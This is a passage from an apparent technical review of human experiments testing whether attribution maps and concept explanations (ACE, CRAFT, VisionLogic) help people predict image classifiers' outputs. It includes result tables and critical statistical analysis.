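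The choice of metric can reverse the ranking. In a separate benchmark of 100 ImageNet explanations, Fel reports Deletion scores of 0.057 for Saliency, 0.073 for Grad-CAM and 0.100 for Occlusion. Lower is better on Deletion, so Saliency ranks as the most faithful. Insertion restores the highest-rated pixels first and measures how quickly the class score rises, so higher is better. Saliency scored 0.126 on Insertion, Grad-CAM 0.232 and Occlusion 0.266, which puts Occlusion first and Saliency last.

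The two methods that helped people most in the husky scenario are also the most faithful when measured by Insertion. The benchmark used different pictures and a different network, so this doesn't show that Insertion would have predicted the human results. But it does mean the well-known finding that faithfulness fails to predict usefulness strictly applies only to Deletion.

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) similarly reports that people's ratings of explanations correlated only weakly with ROAD, another metric that removes pixels. But rating an explanation is different from predicting a classifier's output, so this result adds little to the case against using faithfulness metrics as guides to Utility.

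Perhaps the fox maps were faithful but too complicated for people to take in. The ideal measure of a map's complexity would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the map. Nobody can compute this exactly, so Colin and colleagues approximated it with the map's file size after JPEG compression. Speckled maps produce larger files than smooth ones.

In the husky and wolf task, simpler maps were clearly more useful, and the simplest were the most useful. The leaf results were inconclusive. The fox maps were about as complex as those in the other tasks, so complexity can't explain why every method failed in the fox task. However, complexity was measured by JPEG size, which only roughly matches what people find complicated, and a better measure might give a different answer.

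### Similar regions in both classes

An attribution map doesn't show which property of a highlighted region matters, and the remaining hypothesis was about this missing information. The omission should do the most harm when a map highlights similar-looking regions in both classes, such as the ears of two kinds of fox. The problem hardly arises with huskies and wolves, because people can easily see the difference when snow is highlighted for one class and grass for the other.

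To test this, Colin and colleagues compared the regions each method highlighted in one class with those it highlighted in the other. They used LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in a neural network and approximates human judgments of similarity fairly well. LPIPS measures distance, so they subtracted it from 1 to get a similarity score.

The maps helped less when the regions they highlighted for the two classes were more alike. On foxes, every method had a high similarity score. Of the three measures, only similarity tracked the maps' failure across datasets. Colin and colleagues suggest that beyond some level of similarity, attribution maps may stop being useful, however faithful or simple they are.

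This is a correlation over three datasets. Six methods on each give eighteen points, but the methods within a task share the same pictures, network and baseline group, so the points are far from independent. The useless maps are mostly those from the fox task, which differed from the others in several ways. It used a general-purpose network with a thousand classes and no simple rule built in, and the network misclassified half of the pictures. Half of the husky pictures were also misclassified, so errors alone can't account for the fox task's low scores. But a complicated or inconsistent rule would explain the low scores about as well as similar-looking regions would.

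A cleaner test would use the same network and vary the pair of classes. If maps helped people predict a ResNet50 on classes with very different highlighted regions, and helped steadily less as the regions became more alike, similarity would be a much more convincing cause. The pairs would also need to be matched for how well people predict without maps.

### From "where" to "what"

Colin and colleagues concluded that making attribution maps more faithful or less cluttered was unlikely to solve the problem. People need to know *what* the model responded to as well as *where* it was, and the researchers called for methods that supply the missing information.

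*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a different method, describes the same limitation. It discusses a photograph that a network classified as a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker. The attribution map mainly highlighted the bird's head, with its black eye and red stripe, but didn't show whether colour or shape was decisive. Attribution maps for this network almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species, so they gave viewers little help in telling one bird from another.

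Achtibat and colleagues then split the map into separate maps for individual channels of the network and showed, for each channel, other pictures in which it had mattered. They named the channels themselves, with labels such as "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots". The most relevant feature for this output was the dotted texture on the bird's body, which a viewer would not have guessed from a map centred on the head. This example shows that a single heatmap can hide the relevant property, but not that people predict better once they know it.

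Saliency maps can't show general properties of a picture, such as its colour or image quality, because these don't belong to particular pixels. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), the maps led participants to notice the highlighted features and suggest them as reasons for the output. The paper warns that maps may lead people to give general properties too little weight, and recommends adding a more global account of what the model responds to. If the fox network partly used the overall tone of a photograph, a participant studying highlighted ears would miss that influence.

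A highlighted region can also give false reassurance. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) had people predict whether a model would correctly answer a question about a picture. They were right 57.18% of the time without explanations and 56.87% with maps of the regions the model attended to. A second map, marking regions likely to cause errors, was especially helpful when the model attended to the relevant region but answered incorrectly. For many misclassified foxes, the map may likewise highlight the animal's face without indicating that the label is wrong.

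Knowing where a network looked is enough for some purposes. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 participants pictures masked so that only the regions marked by an explanation stood out, then asked them to name the object. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, the method with the lowest score on foxes. The paper calls this task forward simulation, but naming a visible object is different from predicting a model's output on a new picture. A map that leaves a fox's face in view will do very well on this task, even if the viewer doesn't know why the network calls some red foxes kit foxes.

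Fel later suggested, as an alternative to the "what" hypothesis, that the problem may be the model itself, which might use strategies so unlike human ones that no explanation of them would be easy to apply. Networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and some may be easier for people to predict. If so, the remedy is to train networks whose strategies are closer to people's, and better explanations of the existing fox network might achieve very little.

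The 2022 experiments don't show which of these hypotheses is right, because every explanation of the fox network was a map of where to look. Fel and colleagues tested the "what" for the same network by using concept explanations in the same three tasks. A clear gain on foxes would support the "what" hypothesis. Another failure could mean that the concepts were poor, that the network worked too differently from people, or that fifteen examples were too few.

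## How the tested concept methods work and what participants see

Fel and colleagues tested concept explanations from ACE (automated concept-based explanation) and their own method, CRAFT (concept recursive activation factorisation). Both methods extract concepts from a network's activations and then estimate how much each concept affects the output. They do both steps differently, so participants studying the same classifier could see quite different concepts depending on the method.

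### ACE: clusters of similar segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, designed ACE to find concepts without the hand-collected pictures that TCAV needs. ACE cuts pictures of one class into segments, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues used 50 training pictures per class and divided each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. This gave 7,250 segments per class.

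A classifier's input has a fixed size, so ACE resizes each segment and fills the rest of the frame with uniform grey. It then runs the segments through the network and records their activations at one layer. The K-means algorithm groups the segments into 25 clusters by how similar their activations are, on the assumption that segments with similar activations also look alike to people.

ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster and drops clusters that are small or come from only a few pictures. If grass appears in only one photograph of a police van, ACE should drop its segments, but it should keep those of asphalt, which appears in almost every such photograph. At most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments remain.

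Finally, ACE ranks the clusters by their TCAV scores. TCAV finds the boundary that best separates the activations of a concept's examples from those of other pictures. The concept's direction, *v*, is perpendicular to this boundary, as *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) explains. The score is the share of the class's pictures for which a tiny step along *v* would raise the class score:

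TCAV score = (number of pictures *x* with ∇*h*(*g*(*x*)) · *v* > 0) / (number of pictures)

Here *g* computes the activations for a picture, *h* turns the activations into a class score, and ∇*h* is the gradient of that score. A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step towards the concept would raise the class score for 90% of the pictures. The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the increase.

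Some results were unexpected. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them. Someone who knew that jerseys mattered most might correctly predict the label "basketball" for a picture of a player without a ball.

The researchers also pasted examples of each class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network correctly labelled more than 80% of these collages. So knowing a few concepts can sometimes be enough to predict the output, at least when the picture contains nothing else. Real photographs usually also contain features that count towards other classes.

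### Where ACE can go wrong

The grey filling can distort the activations, because networks rarely see objects surrounded by flat grey during training. Two segments might then end up in the same cluster because of their outlines or the amount of grey around them. Fel and colleagues also object that ACE assigns each segment to only one cluster, so a segment showing both snow and fur has to count as one or the other. They worry about how much information ACE loses when it discards outliers.

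The user also has to choose the layer. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of Inception-V3 and chose "mixed_8". Earlier layers were better at grouping colours and textures, and later ones at grouping objects. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that uses ACE, defaults to the layer "mixed4c" and 10 clusters. The choice of layer matters because, as *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports, a concept vector in one layer may have no counterpart with the same effect in another. A poor result for ACE in a human experiment could therefore be partly due to its settings.

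ACE can also return what looks like the same concept several times. In one case, it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as separate concepts, all with similarly high scores. The network may treat them differently, but a participant then has to learn three concepts when one might be enough.

### CRAFT: concepts that add up

CRAFT starts from pictures that the model assigns to a class, whether or not the model is right. For the snow classifier, the "wolf" pictures would include huskies on snow, whereas ACE would select pictures by their true labels. CRAFT's selection method seems better suited to forward simulation, since participants have to predict the model's errors as well as its correct outputs.

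CRAFT cuts random rectangular crops from these pictures and resizes them to fill the frame, so it needs no grey filling. Many current networks are already trained on crops. For the usual kind of image network, CRAFT averages each activation over all positions in the crop. According to Fel and colleagues, an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues could treat grass at the top and bottom of a picture as different concepts. Averaging removes this distinction within a crop.

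The result is a table of activations, *A*, with one row per crop. Its entries can't be negative, because CRAFT uses layers that output only zero or positive numbers. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ, with *U* ≥ 0 and *W* ≥ 0

Each column of *W* is a concept, stored as a pattern of activations. Each row of *U* records how strongly each concept is present in one crop. The user sets the number of concepts, which was 25 in Fel and colleagues' experiments. The algorithm then searches for the *U* and *W* that minimize the sum of squared differences between *A* and *UW*ᵀ.

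Suppose a network has three activations, and CRAFT finds two concepts in three crops. One concept has the pattern (2, 0, 1) and the other has (0, 3, 1). Someone looks at the crops and names the concepts "snow" and "fur".

| Crop | Snow strength | Fur strength | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare snow | 2 | 0 | 2 × (2, 0, 1) = (4, 0, 2) |
| Animal's flank | 0 | 1 | 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (0, 3, 1) |
| Flank against snow | 1 | 1 | (2, 0, 1) + (0, 3, 1) = (2, 3, 2) |

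The two columns of strengths form *U*, and the activations form *A*. The fit is exact here but only approximate with real activations.

K-means with two clusters would group the flank against snow with the plain flank, because its activations are closer to those of the plain flank (a distance of 2.2) than to those of the bare snow (3.6). The explanation would then omit the snow in that crop. NMF records both concepts. Since no number is negative, concepts can only add to one another, so we can read each crop as a list of the concepts it contains.

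For a new picture, CRAFT keeps *W* fixed and finds the non-negative strengths that best reproduce the picture's activations. In the toy example, a picture with activations (6, 3, 4) has a snow strength of 3 and a fur strength of 1.

CRAFT shows people a concept by displaying the image crops in which it is strongest. These crops don't always show an object. When Fel applied CRAFT to a network that recognises railway signals, the leading concept for white signals seemed to be a distortion along the edges of the picture. This supported his earlier suspicion that the network was relying on the frame.

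A set of activations may have more than one good factorisation, and finding the best one exactly is impractical for large tables. CRAFT improves *U* and *W* in turn until it reaches a solution, which may not be the best overall. Fel and colleagues report little variation between runs, but they seem to have measured it in faithfulness scores, so it is less clear that repeated runs would show participants the same concepts.

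### How much a concept matters

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1. It rebuilds the activations from these altered strengths, passes them through the rest of the network and records the class score, *Y*. After many repetitions, it can calculate how much of the variation in the score involves each concept. This share is the concept's total Sobol index:

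*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | *M*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

*M*₋ᵢ stands for the random multipliers of every concept except concept *i*. The numerator is the variance of the score when only concept *i* changes, averaged over the values of the other multipliers. The denominator is the total variance of the score.

Suppose the crop has snow and fur strengths of 1, and the "wolf" score equals 3 × snow + 1 × fur. Varying the snow produces nine times as much variance in the score as varying the fur, so the indices are 0.9 for snow and 0.1 for fur. TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1, because a small step towards either one always raises the "wolf" score.

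One concept's effect on the score can also depend on another concept. If the "wolf" score were snow × fur, each concept would have an index of about 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the concepts.

However, the Sobol index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score, which people also need to know to predict an output. If the "wolf" score were 3 × snow − 1 × fur, the index for fur would still be 0.1. A participant might wrongly assume that fur raises the "wolf" score because it is common in pictures the model calls wolves.

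Fel and colleagues compared the two rankings by removing concepts in order of importance, and by adding them back in the same order. Over 100,000 ImageNet pictures, the class score changed faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking, which suggests that the Sobol ranking is more faithful to the network. But the test probably favours Sobol somewhat, because the test and the Sobol index both measure how the score changes when concepts are weakened, while TCAV measures only the effect of tiny changes.

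### Finding a concept in one picture

CRAFT can locate a concept such as snow in a particular photograph, which global concepts alone don't do. It applies an attribution method such as Grad-CAM to the strength of the snow concept instead of to the class score. This produces a concept attribution map for snow, and CRAFT can produce another for fur.

Gradient-based methods require calculating how a small change to a pixel would alter the concept's strength. The network's ordinary gradients give the pixel's effect on the activations, but the activations' effect on the strength is harder to calculate because the strength comes from a search for the best fit rather than a simple formula.

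CRAFT solves this with *implicit differentiation*. When the search has found its solution, certain equations hold, which we can write together as *F* = 0. If the activations change slightly, the strengths must change by exactly the amount that keeps *F* at zero. In simplified form, with the concepts in *W* held fixed, this gives

∂*U*/∂*A* = −(∂*F*/∂*U*)⁻¹ (∂*F*/∂*A*)

The full version also covers *W* and the extra variables that keep the strengths from going negative. In the toy picture with activations (6, 3, 4), raising the first activation by 0.1 would raise the snow strength by about 0.04 and barely change the fur strength. Combining these effects with the network's ordinary gradients shows which pixels matter for each concept.

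A bright area on the snow map means that the network detected snow there, but the snow may have little effect on the class score, even if it fills the picture. To predict the output from the maps, a person also needs some idea of which concepts are important.

### Splitting concepts and testing their coherence

In a network's later layers, pictures of the same class have increasingly similar activations, and separate features can merge into a concept that people can't understand. CRAFT can split such a concept by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorising their activations again at an earlier layer. This makes the method less dependent on a single layer, but someone still has to judge which concepts need splitting.

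Fel and colleagues ran two experiments to check whether splitting makes concepts more coherent. Of the 73 volunteers, 36 worked in machine learning and 37 had no expertise in it. In the intruder experiment, they saw five crops from the same class, four showing one concept and one showing another, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would give 20% accuracy.

Experts were right 70.2% of the time with the original concepts and 74.8% with the sub-concepts (*p* = 0.18). Laypeople improved from 61.1% to 67.0% (*p* = 0.043). Only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant, but the two gains are too similar to suggest that splitting concepts helps laypeople more than experts.

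In the binary-choice experiment, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose the group it fitted better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76.1% of the time and laypeople 75.0%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is limited evidence for the method, because a sub-concept is a narrower selection of the same crops, and any sensible way of narrowing the group would probably make its members look more alike.

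Neither experiment shows that concepts help people predict a model's outputs. Someone can spot a crop of grass among four crops of snow without knowing anything about the classifier. To predict an output, they also need to know whether the model uses snow, which label snow favours, and how the model classifies a picture that also contains evidence for the other label.

Even an untrained network can produce coherent concepts. When Fel and colleagues used a network with random weights, CRAFT grouped crops mainly by colour. People could probably easily find a green crop among blue ones, but this wouldn't help them predict anything useful.

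In a similar intruder test by Ghorbani and colleagues, thirty people picked the odd one out of six images with 99% accuracy for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. Yet ACE helped people predict outputs less than CRAFT did in all three scenarios. The two intruder tests used different pictures and questions, so ACE's 99% doesn't mean that its concepts are more coherent than CRAFT's.

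People may also agree that some images belong together but disagree about what the images show. Ghorbani and colleagues asked participants to describe each of ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". The two groups would make different predictions about a picture of someone seen from behind.

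### What participants saw in each condition

The prediction experiment followed Colin and colleagues' protocol, so participants saw explanations while learning but not during the tests. The original instructions for the fox task, reproduced in Fel's thesis, also told people that the AI had answered "red fox" half the time and "kit fox" the other half.

The table shows what the explanation contained and how many people Fel and colleagues analysed in each condition.

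| Condition | Explanation during the learning phase | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | ACE's global concepts | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| CRAFTCO | CRAFT's global concepts | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| CRAFT | CRAFT's global concepts and concept attribution maps | 32 | 32 | 22 |

(Fel and colleagues give a total of 84 participants for the husky task, but the three groups add up to 76, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

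When a classifier labels a photograph of a husky on snow as a wolf, a Grad-CAM heatmap might highlight the ground. With CRAFTCO, the participant sees groups of crops from other pictures, and one group might show only snow. CRAFT adds maps of where each concept occurs in the husky photograph, so the participant doesn't have to work out that the highlighted ground and the crops of snow show the same feature. ACE's global concepts are groups of segments, which follow the outlines of things in the picture.

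Comparing CRAFT with CRAFTCO tests what the maps add, provided that the two groups of participants are similar. Comparing ACE with CRAFTCO is harder to interpret because, although both show only global concepts, the methods differ in how they select pictures, cut them up, group the pieces and rank the groups. If CRAFTCO does better, we can't tell which of these differences was responsible.

The concept conditions also give people more pictures to learn from. A baseline participant sees five examples per session, while someone in the CRAFTCO condition sees those five plus crops from many other pictures that the model put in the same class. Some of the benefit might come from this extra material and not from the way CRAFT sorted it. A group shown randomly chosen crops from the same pictures would have tested this, but there was no such group.

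The participants may also have differed slightly. Both the concept experiments and the earlier heatmap experiments recruited Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates above 98%. But Fel and colleagues required 5,000 completed tasks, while the earlier study looked for workers with 10,000 or with the platform's "Master" qualification. This probably made little difference, since everyone went through the same screening.

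## Where concept explanations beat attribution maps, and where they did not

On huskies and wolves, people who studied CRAFT's concepts, with maps of where each one occurred, predicted the classifier's outputs far better than people who studied any attribution map. On leaves, CRAFT did about as well as the best attribution maps. On foxes, people who studied CRAFT or ACE concepts scored below people who had seen no explanation. The "what" hypothesis predicts almost the reverse pattern, with concepts helping most when two classes differ in a detail that a heatmap can't show.

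### Scores in the three tasks

The table shows how often participants in each condition correctly predicted the classifier's output. The baseline and attribution results come from the 2022 experiments, and for each task the table includes the attribution map with the highest average.

| Task | Explanation while learning | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
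| Husky or wolf | None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 61.6% | 1 |
| | Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| | ACE | 68.8% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 1.15 |
| | CRAFTCO | 82.4% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 84.8% | 1.38 |
| | CRAFT | 90.6% | 97.3% | 95.5% | 94.5% | 1.53 |
| Leaves | None | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% | 75.2% | 1 |
| | SmoothGrad | 83.0% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 1.13 |
| | ACE | 79.8% | 73.8% | 82.1% | 78.6% | 1.05 |
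| | CRAFTCO | 78.8% | 85.5% | 89.4% | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| | CRAFT | 86.2% | 86.6% | 85.5% | 86.1% | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | None | 58.8% | 62.2% | 58.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| | Saliency | 61.7% | 60.2% | 58.2% | 60.0% | 1.00 |
| | ACE | 48.4% | 46.5% | 46.1% | 47.0% | 0.78 |
| | CRAFTCO | 55.5% | 49.5% | 53.3% | 52.8% | 0.88 |
| | CRAFT | 56.5% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 52.2% | 0.87 |

ACE did not beat the best attribution map in any task. On the husky task, its average matched Integrated Gradients' and was more than eleven points below Grad-CAM's. So replacing a heatmap with concepts does not help by itself, and a lot depends on which concepts people see.

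CRAFTCO beat ACE by 14 points on huskies and by about six on each of the other tasks. Differences between the two methods could explain this, but so could poor settings for ACE, which are hard to rule out because Fel and colleagues don't give its layer or number of clusters when they describe the experiment.

### How much could be chance

Fel and colleagues write in their abstract that CRAFT "significantly improves on two of the three test scenarios", but they report no significance test for the concept conditions in either their results section or their appendix on the human experiments. We can still make a rough estimate from the group sizes, which ranged from 22 to 32 people.

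Each participant predicted 21 new outputs, so the 32 people in CRAFT's husky group gave 672 answers. If every answer were independent, the standard error of a proportion *p* based on *N* answers would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). This gives 0.9 percentage points for CRAFT's 94.5% and 1.5 points for Grad-CAM's 82.5%, assuming 30 people in the Grad-CAM group. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9² + 1.5²), or about 1.8 points. A difference of two standard errors is roughly the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

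This is a lower bound on the error, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. The 2022 results give an idea of how much this matters. An ANOVA's F value compares the variation between groups with the variation between people in the same group, so we can use the F values and group averages that Colin and colleagues published to calculate how much people in the same group differed. If the tests used each person's average score, as their degrees of freedom suggest, the standard deviation within a group was about 14 points on huskies, 10 on leaves and 11 on foxes. With 21 answers per person, chance alone would produce standard deviations of about 10, 9 and 11 points.

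The next table gives both estimates for the most important comparisons. Neither research team published these error figures.

| Comparison | Difference in average accuracy | Standard error if answers are independent | Standard error allowing for differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies: CRAFT against Grad-CAM | +12.0 points | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Huskies: CRAFT against CRAFTCO | +9.6 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
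| Huskies: CRAFTCO against Grad-CAM | +2.4 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Leaves: CRAFT against SmoothGrad | +1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Leaves: CRAFT against no explanation | +10.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Foxes: CRAFT against no explanation | −7.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Foxes: ACE against no explanation | −12.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The larger estimate is probably too high for CRAFT on huskies, because people's scores can't vary much when the average is close to 100%. The eight husky participants missing from the published group sizes matter little, since adding them to any one group would only slightly reduce its error.

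Reusing the 2022 baseline is a more serious problem. If the later participants were better or worse at such tasks than the 2022 participants, all the concept scores would be too high or too low.

However, this can't easily explain the overall pattern, because participants recruited under the same rules scored very high on huskies and very low on foxes. It also doesn't affect comparisons between ACE, CRAFTCO and CRAFT if Fel and colleagues recruited those three groups in the same way, as they seem to have done.

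### Huskies and wolves: crops and maps together

With CRAFT, the average participant correctly predicted almost 20 of the 21 husky and wolf outputs, compared with about 17 with Grad-CAM and 13 without an explanation. People made 86% fewer errors with CRAFT than without an explanation, and 54% fewer with Grad-CAM. After only five pictures, the CRAFT group was right 90.6% of the time, better than any attribution group in any of the three tests.

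The concept explanation's lead over Grad-CAM is more than three standard errors, even on the cautious estimate. This is the strongest evidence that a concept explanation can help people predict a classifier's outputs better than a heatmap can.

Most of this lead came from the concept attribution maps. With global concepts alone, CRAFTCO beat Grad-CAM by only 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. Seeing crops of snow from other pictures helped about as much as seeing a heatmap over the ground. Adding the maps raised the score by another 9.6 points, about 2.5 times the larger standard error. This is good evidence that the maps helped, though it is weaker than the evidence that the concepts and maps together beat Grad-CAM.

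The combination may work so well because people don't have to match the crops of snow to the ground in each photograph themselves.

To test this, researchers could give participants CRAFT's global concepts with one ordinary Grad-CAM map. If these participants predicted the classifier's outputs as well as the CRAFT group, separate maps for each concept would be unnecessary.

Snow is also an unusually convenient concept. It covers a large area, so a random crop often contains nothing else. People already have a word for it, so a participant can turn the crops into a short rule ("snow means wolf") and remember it during the test, when the explanation is no longer shown. And since this classifier associates snow with one label and grass with the other, people rarely need to weigh several concepts.

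Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label, and suggest adding automatically generated captions. If easily named concepts explain the husky result, captions should help most when the crops are hard to describe. But nobody seems to have tested whether people predict better from concepts they can name. Asking participants to write down the rule they were using would be an easy first step.

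The result may not extend to less obvious biases. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment by Sixt and co-authors, who generated artificial pictures so that they knew which features biased a model. People identified those features no better with concept-based or counterfactual explanations than with no explanation. The experiment tested whether people could identify features, not whether they could predict outputs, and its concept method may have been worse than CRAFT. Still, the experiment suggests that concepts don't reliably reveal a bias.

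### Leaves: a tie with the heatmaps

CRAFT has the highest Utility score of any method on leaves, but its lead over SmoothGrad is only 1.1 percentage points, or about one extra correct answer for every four participants. Since the standard error is at least two points, SmoothGrad or Saliency, which averaged 84.8%, could easily come first if the experiment were run again.

The evidence for CRAFT's advantage over the no-explanation baseline is much stronger. The difference is 10.9 points, which is more than four standard errors and equals 44% of the baseline group's error rate. So the claim of a significant improvement on leaves seems justified relative to no explanation, but not relative to attribution maps. As with the attribution maps, some of this gain may come from botanical knowledge.

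The concept attribution maps made little difference overall. CRAFT's average was 1.5 points higher than CRAFTCO's, well within the error. The maps may have helped people learn faster. The CRAFT group scored 86.2% in the first test and hardly changed after that, while the CRAFTCO group started at 78.8% but reached 89.4% in the third test, the best result for any condition on leaves. Perhaps people can learn to find the concepts in a picture without maps if they see enough examples. But each person gave only seven answers per test, so the difference between these groups in any one test has a standard error of at least three points, and it would take a larger experiment to confirm the pattern.

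CRAFT participants still mispredicted 14% of the outputs, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain why concepts gained so little over heatmaps.

The concept maps may have been too coarse to show fine cues such as veins. In the CRAFT paper's main example, Fel and colleagues locate the concepts with Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are too coarse for such cues. If they also used it in the human experiment, the map for a vein pattern would have covered much of the surrounding leaf. CRAFT works with other attribution methods, so researchers could repeat the leaf task with finer maps.

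People may also have found the concepts themselves hard to use. Most people can describe snow, but few have words for the difference between two patterns of leaf veins. Without those words, people would have to remember the pattern as an image and compare it with each new leaf. A botanist who knows the vocabulary might gain more from the same crops. These are guesses, because the experiment tested neither finer maps nor botanists.

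### Foxes: no help where concepts should have mattered most

Chance accuracy in the fox task was 50%. Participants who had studied CRAFT's concepts, with or without maps, scored slightly above that, and those who had studied ACE's concepts scored slightly below it, but none of these three averages is clearly different from 50%. The baseline group learned enough from the pictures and outputs alone to score 59.9%.

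Fel and colleagues write that no method appears to exceed the baseline on foxes and that more work is needed. But in their results, some methods appear to do worse than the baseline. CRAFT's shortfall of 7.8 points is about two and a half standard errors, which would pass the usual significance threshold if it were the only comparison. CRAFTCO's shortfall is almost as large, and ACE's is more than four standard errors.

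Part of this gap may be due to the baseline group scoring high by chance. In 2022, the eight fox groups did not differ significantly from one another, and they averaged 57.0% overall. CRAFT and CRAFTCO are four or five points below this steadier figure, or just under two standard errors. ACE is still ten points below it. So ACE's concepts probably made people worse at predicting the fox network, while CRAFT's may have made them slightly worse or had no effect. A large benefit from either method is very unlikely.

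CRAFT beat the best attribution map by 12 points on huskies and by one on leaves, but scored eight points below the best map on foxes. This pattern is a problem for the "what" hypothesis, which implies that concepts should add most on foxes and least on huskies, where the location is already informative.

But the experiment tested only one way of showing people the "what". For the English springer, a dog breed, CRAFT's concepts included eyes, a nose and fluffy ears. Its concepts for two kinds of fox may well have been similar, with a group of ear images for each. A participant could compare the two groups, which a heatmap does not allow, but would still have to work out whether the network responds to the shape of the ears, their colour or the fur around them. Showing people a sentence such as "large ears count towards kit fox" would test the hypothesis more directly, if the sentence were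 true of the network.

People may also have learned about foxes from the concepts instead of about the network. CRAFT, unlike ACE, selects pictures by the network's output, but this makes little difference if the network labels most of its training pictures correctly. The crops for "red fox" would then mainly show what typical red foxes look like. Someone who learned this and named the animal in each test picture would score about 50%, because the network was wrong on half of them.

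This would explain why all three concept groups ended up near 50%, and why the husky concepts did not have the same effect, since wolves in that biased collection come with snow and the crops would show it. If participants were naming the animal, they should have been right on most of the pictures that the network classified correctly and wrong on most of the others. This would be easy to check with separate accuracies for the two kinds of picture, but the published figures combine them. If this is the problem, one remedy would be to extract a separate set of concepts from the pictures the network misclassified, so that people can see what a misclassified red fox has in common with a kit fox.

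The network may also have no simple rule for people to find, a possibility the attribution results had already raised. More examples might help in principle, but the results show no sign that they did. CRAFT's accuracy fell from 56.5% in the first test to 49.4% in the third, and ACE's also fell slightly.

The network's strategy may be too unlike people's for them to predict its outputs. Fel explored this possibility in his thesis by training networks to imitate human explanations as well as classify pictures. Their strategies became more like people's, and their accuracy improved. Researchers could run the fox task on an ordinary network and on one trained this way, using the same concept method for both. If people could predict only the second network's outputs, the problem would lie more with the network than with the explanation.

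### A later run with new participants

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the protocol with 465 participants. They compared ACE and CRAFT with their own method, also called VisionLogic, and recruited new baseline and control groups. They kept huskies and foxes but replaced the leaves with otters and beavers.

VisionLogic tries to make sure that the regions people see affect the network's output. It adds up the contributions of the network's final features, largest first, until they reproduce the original output. For each of these features, it blurs parts of the picture until the feature's activation crosses a threshold and the feature counts as switched off. The blurred region becomes part of the explanation, and a person looks for what these regions have in common across pictures.

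Geng and colleagues report that VisionLogic had a higher Utility score than ACE and CRAFT in all three tasks, and that the differences were significant in the husky/wolf and otter/beaver tasks. In the fox task, they mark the baseline's score as the best, so testing the regions in this way does not seem to have solved the problem either.

This table gives the average accuracy over the three tests for ACE and the two comparison groups.

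| Task | No explanation | Control map | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68.2% | 63.0% | 68.7% |
| Otter or beaver | 89.0% | 88.8% | 85.5% |
| Red fox or kit fox | 85.7% | 79.7% | 80.0% |

On huskies, ACE's Utility fell from 1.15 in Fel and colleagues' 2022 experiment to 1.01 in Geng and colleagues' experiment. Most of the drop came from the baseline group, whose accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.2%. Accuracy among people who studied ACE's concepts fell only from 71.0% to 68.7%. ACE's original gain may therefore have come partly from an unusually weak baseline group, although Geng and colleagues may also have used different pictures or a different classifier.

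The higher baseline affects CRAFT's score too, because a method's Utility depends on the baseline and can vary between runs. With a baseline of 68.2%, even perfect predictions would give a Utility of 1.47, below CRAFT's earlier 1.53. Dividing CRAFT's original accuracy of 94.5% by the new baseline gives 1.39, which would still be a large benefit. CRAFT's 12-point lead over Grad-CAM does not depend on the baseline.

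The accuracy of people without explanations changed even more on foxes, from 59.9% in 2022 to 85.7% in the new test. This may be because the classifier was right about most of the new foxes, so participants could do well by naming the animal. If so, the new task is a much weaker test of whether people can anticipate the network's mistakes. The otter and beaver task may have the same weakness, since most people can recognise both animals and the baseline without explanations was 89.0%.

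ACE again scored below the baseline on foxes. However, the control group did equally badly with a map that contained no information about the classifier, which suggests that ACE's concepts need not have been misleading. Any extra material may distract people from the pictures and outputs when those are enough to make predictions.

Nobody seems to have repeated the leaf task with concept explanations, or independently replicated the CRAFT experiment with the original pictures and classifiers. In both experiments, the researchers' own method performed best. Each may have improved on earlier methods, but the researchers also chose the settings for the competing methods and probably knew their own method best. A team with no method of its own could test all the methods together, with one new baseline group and the same pictures for everyone.

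## Human tests with the concept explanation in view

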